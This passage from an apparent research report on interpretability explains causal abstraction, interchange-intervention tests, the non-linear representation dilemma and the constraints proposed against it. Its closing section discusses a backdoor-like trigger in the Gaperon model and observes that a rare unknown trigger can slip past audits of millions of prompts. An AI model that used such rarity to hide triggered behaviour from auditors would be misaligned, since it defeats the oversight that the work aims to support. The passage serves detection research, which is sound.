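Interpretability researchers have a formal version of Chalmers's requirement, called causal abstraction. Let $i$ be a change that an experimenter makes inside a network. Let $\tau$ translate the network's states into the states of an algorithm, and let $\omega$ translate changes to the network into changes to the algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every change that $\omega$ covers,

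$$\tau(\text{network after } i) = \text{algorithm after } \omega(i)$$

Changing the network and then translating the result into the algorithm's terms must give the same answer as translating the change and then running the algorithm with that change. Geiger, Harding and Icard propose this as an account of what it means for a system to implement a computation in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025).

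Each variable in the algorithm usually has to correspond to its own part of the network. Since networks often spread a variable over many neurons, researchers recode each layer's activations with an **alignment map**, then divide the recoded numbers among the variables. The map must be invertible so that researchers can edit these numbers and turn them back into activations. In DAS, for example, the map is a rotation.

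To test an algorithm, researchers use interchange interventions, which copy the part for one variable from one run into another. Suppose a network sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that both contain matching objects or neither does. The proposed algorithm first judges each pair, then compares the two judgements:

| Run | Objects | Left pair matches? | Right pair matches? | Answer |
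|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A A, B C | Yes | No | No |
| Source | A D, E E | No | Yes | No |
| Base with the left judgement from the source | A A, B C | No | No | Yes |

If the network also changes its answer to "yes" when the experimenter copies the corresponding part of its activations, the swap counts as a success. **Interchange-intervention accuracy** is the share of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* that even a score of 100% doesn't establish causal abstraction, because the measure checks only outputs, not the steps in between.

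### Why any algorithm can fit

Every swap tests something that did not happen in either run, so this method seems to satisfy Chalmers. But Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that such tests exclude almost nothing if the alignment map can be any invertible function. Any algorithm for a task then matches any network that performs it, under five assumptions:

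- The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts can.
- No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network is large and deep enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task correctly.

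The second assumption looks strong, but they also proved that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies it, ignoring rounding.

The proof builds the algorithm's answers into the map. Suppose the base run above is input number 7 and the source run is input number 12. Because each input has its own activation, the map can recode the base activation as (7, 7) and the source activation as (12, 12). Each coordinate now identifies the whole input, so either one is enough to work out the value of any variable.

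Swapping the first coordinate gives (12, 7). No ordinary input has this code, so the map can decode it as any activation not already assigned to another code. The algorithm's answer after the swap is "yes", so the map decodes (12, 7) as an activation from which the network outputs "yes". The third assumption guarantees that at least one such activation exists, and small changes to it don't affect the output, so there are uncountably many. Only countably many codes need an activation, so an unused one is always available.

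A rival algorithm stores only the first object and works out everything else at the end. Both inputs begin with A, so under this algorithm swapping the first object should leave the answer at "no". A different map decodes (12, 7) as an activation from which the network answers "no". With that map, the same network fits the rival perfectly, but the fit comes from the map, as it did with the stone.

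### Perfect scores from untrained models

Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity to test whether a map that provably exists can also be found in practice. They used Pythia models on the missing-name task described earlier, in which two people appear and one gives something to the other. In the proposed algorithm, a single variable records whether the giver was the first or the second person named. With a non-linear map, interchange-intervention accuracy reached 100% in models with random weights, at all four sizes from 31 to 410 million parameters.

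An untrained model can't do the task, so the theorem doesn't cover this result. The map must have learned to produce the right names by itself, using whatever information about the text the random layers preserved.

As training progressed, simpler maps became sufficient. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% throughout, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached 100% only later. A linear map came close only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy roughly tracked the model's own. This suggests that training made the variable easier to read, but Sutter and colleagues say they can't turn this intuition into a formal argument.

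The choice of map also affected claims about where a variable is. In a small network trained to compare pairs of objects, linear maps found the judgements about the pairs in the early layers but did much worse in the third. Non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so the judgements no longer appeared to be specific to the early layers.

The rival algorithm that stores the first object was hard to fit in practice. Accuracy stayed near 50% with every type of map, although the proof shows that a perfect one exists. A map could score over 99% on 1,000 training examples but no more than 55% on 1.28 million, so it was probably memorising.

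Sutter and colleagues call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. If researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss information that a network encodes non-linearly, but if they allow any map, a match is uninformative. Researchers have proposed several constraints to address it.

### Linear maps

A linear map can only rotate or stretch the space of activations, so it can't contain the table of answers that the proof needs. Another reason to expect linear encodings is that the next layer starts by multiplying the activations by a matrix, so it can easily read a variable that corresponds to a direction. Linear maps remain common. For example, *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) uses one to study how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts.

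Restricting the search to linear encodings excludes variables that some networks encode non-linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe small recurrent networks, trained to repeat sequences, that store each symbol as a direction and its place in the sequence as the size of the vector. They knew of no case in which a large pretrained language model stores a causal variable non-linearly, so the restriction is reasonable for the systems in this report, though far from certain to hold.

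Requiring the map to be linear is also not enough to rule out an arbitrary relabelling. A linear patch can change the model's output through a dormant pathway, as in the MLP of GPT-2. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the maps may learn part of the task themselves.

### Simple maps

Researchers could penalise complicated maps instead of banning non-linear ones. This would exclude the map in the proof, and also the stone, because its mapping needs a separate entry for every step. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much complexity to allow. Researchers had the same argument about probes and, as Sutter and colleagues note, never settled it.

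A simple map can also produce a variable that the system never computes. Geiger, Harding and Icard give the example of a circuit that differs from the pair-matching algorithm. Its two internal values are the judgement about the left pair and the final answer, and it computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It never judges the right pair separately, but an observer can infer that judgement from the other two values. If the left pair matches and the answer is "yes", the right pair must match too.

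This inference gives an invertible map with one logical step, and the map passes every interchange test. In the base run above, the left pair matches and the answer is "no". Copying the inferred right judgement from the source run changes that judgement to "matches", so the map sets the answer to "yes", as the algorithm predicts. Yet the circuit contains no separate judgement of the right pair. The first constraint would exclude this map, because a linear map couldn't make the inference.

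Requiring a simple mapping often still leaves more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed "exactly one of the two inputs is 1". They tested two algorithms for this function and found 159 mappings with perfect interchange-intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. These mappings assigned variables to groups of neurons without any recoding, so the problem arises even with simple mappings.

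They also worked in the opposite direction, first finding parts of the network that could do the task alone and then interpreting them. They found 85 such parts, with an average of 536 consistent interpretations each. Across networks of different sizes, fewer than 2% had exactly one mapping of the first kind, and the number of mappings grew rapidly with network size. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, perhaps because it left less spare capacity.

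The problem may be less severe in a language model than in these networks. Apart from added noise, they had only four possible inputs, so there were only 16 pairs of base and source. Many different algorithms will agree on so few cases. A larger network trained on handwritten digits still had at least 3,209 working parts in its last few layers, but these layers were also very small. Méloux and colleagues don't show that the ambiguity persists in transformers, though they reasonably ask for an argument that it would go away.

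### New inputs

A map that has memorised answers should fail on inputs it wasn't trained on. Sutter and colleagues first tested their maps on new sentences that reused names from training. When they then changed only the names, using none from training, they could no longer match the algorithm to the untrained 410-million-parameter model, even with a complex map. The trained model still scored 100% with a non-linear map and did fairly well with a linear one.

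Geiger, Harding and Icard argue for generalisation, but they accept that a network really does implement every algorithm that the theorem gives it. For one fixed network and one fixed behaviour, an experimenter can use even a contrived map to produce every change that the algorithm describes, and they see no reason to ask for more. But researchers rarely want to understand only the cases they have already observed. They also want to know what the network will do with new inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that.

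They illustrate this with a child who can compare a pair of shapes with a pair of faces. If the child judges each pair and then compares the judgements, the same method should work when arrows replace the faces. A child who had only memorised the answers to particular combinations would fail. They think an algorithm is more likely to predict behaviour in new cases like this if its variables correspond to parts the system itself uses. They cite a study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict a model's behaviour on new versions of a task, such as comparing prices in a different currency.

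A claim about a latent state is a prediction about conditions that have not occurred. If the map fails on new inputs, the claim is false as well as unhelpful, so the distinction between a true description and a useful one doesn't apply to latent states.

This constraint also has a drawback, because a failure on new inputs may mean either that the map overfitted its training data or that the network itself handles those inputs differently. A real stored disposition can be very narrow, such as one triggered only by three particular words. Researchers therefore have to say in advance which new inputs the map should work on.

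### An untrained network for comparison

Researchers can also train the same kind of map on a network with random weights. If it scores as well on that network, its score on the trained network is not evidence of anything learned in training. The 100% scores on the missing-name task fail this check.

Comparison with an untrained network is less useful for measuring how well an algorithm fits, because the untrained network can be easier to match. Its layers preserve nearly all the information in the input, which a powerful map can use to produce a match. Training can make some of that information harder to extract. In the two smallest Pythia models, accuracy was lower after full training than before any training, so subtracting the untrained score would give a negative number. The comparison also can't be used to choose between algorithms that fit only the trained network.

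### Use by the network's own later layers

The circuit with the inferred judgement passes every interchange test, but in its wiring the output only copies the final answer, and no later step reads a judgement about the right pair. Requiring the network's own later layers to use a variable excludes this case. It also excludes the map in the proof, where the later layers receive an activation that means "yes" and do not use the proposed variable.

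Geiger, Harding and Icard set three conditions for a state to represent something: it must carry the information, the system must use that information in the task, and the state must be able to misrepresent. If a network wrongly treats two different objects as the same, an observer could say that its "same" state was mistaken, or could redefine the state to include the error. If observers redefine a label after every error, it can never be wrong and it predicts nothing, as with the suppressed urge to answer 2.

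Testing for use means checking the parts an explanation leaves out as well as those it includes. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues compared over thirty measures on simulated systems whose correct explanations were known, including a gas, logic circuits and an old processor chip. Only causal measures reliably separated valid explanations from invalid ones, and only if the tests also disturbed the omitted parts to check that they had no effect. Interchange-intervention accuracy caught two of six planted flaws, while the team's own measure caught all six. They concede that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

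This constraint is hard to apply to latent states because they have little or no effect on the current output. Researchers must find a condition that can occur and show that later layers would use the latent state under that condition. Copying whole states between ordinary runs removes some of the freedom in choosing a map, but it doesn't show which variable in the copied state had the effect.

### A stored disposition and a held activation

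Gaperon's switch to French is a stored disposition that meets most of these constraints. Kulumba and colleagues replaced whole states, so they had no alignment map to overfit. They found that the last MLP uses the trigger's signal.

The algorithm that leads from the trigger to the French text is still uncertain. This doesn't cast doubt on the disposition, because any algorithm that fits the model must include the same condition and effect. Calling the disposition a suppressed wish to speak French would add no predictions.

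An unknown trigger is much harder to establish. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues found that if an explanation is wrong on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the number of tests needed to expose it grows in proportion to $1/p$, regardless of the network's size. If a trigger occurs in one in a million prompts, an auditor needs about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Until the trigger appears, an algorithm without it fits the observations just as well.

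The usual problem with a held activation is choosing the right label. When Agarwal copied the vector for "Japan" over the one for "France", the model's answer changed to the capital of Japan. The experiment used no learned map, and later layers clearly used the vector. But the answer would change in the same way whether the vector represented the country or already represented its capital.

Asking about language and continent can distinguish these labels, because the same swap should change those answers if the vector holds the country but not if it holds only the capital. Anthropic's swap of "France" for "China" in Claude passed a test of this kind, but many similar swaps failed, so a label that works for one concept may not work for another.
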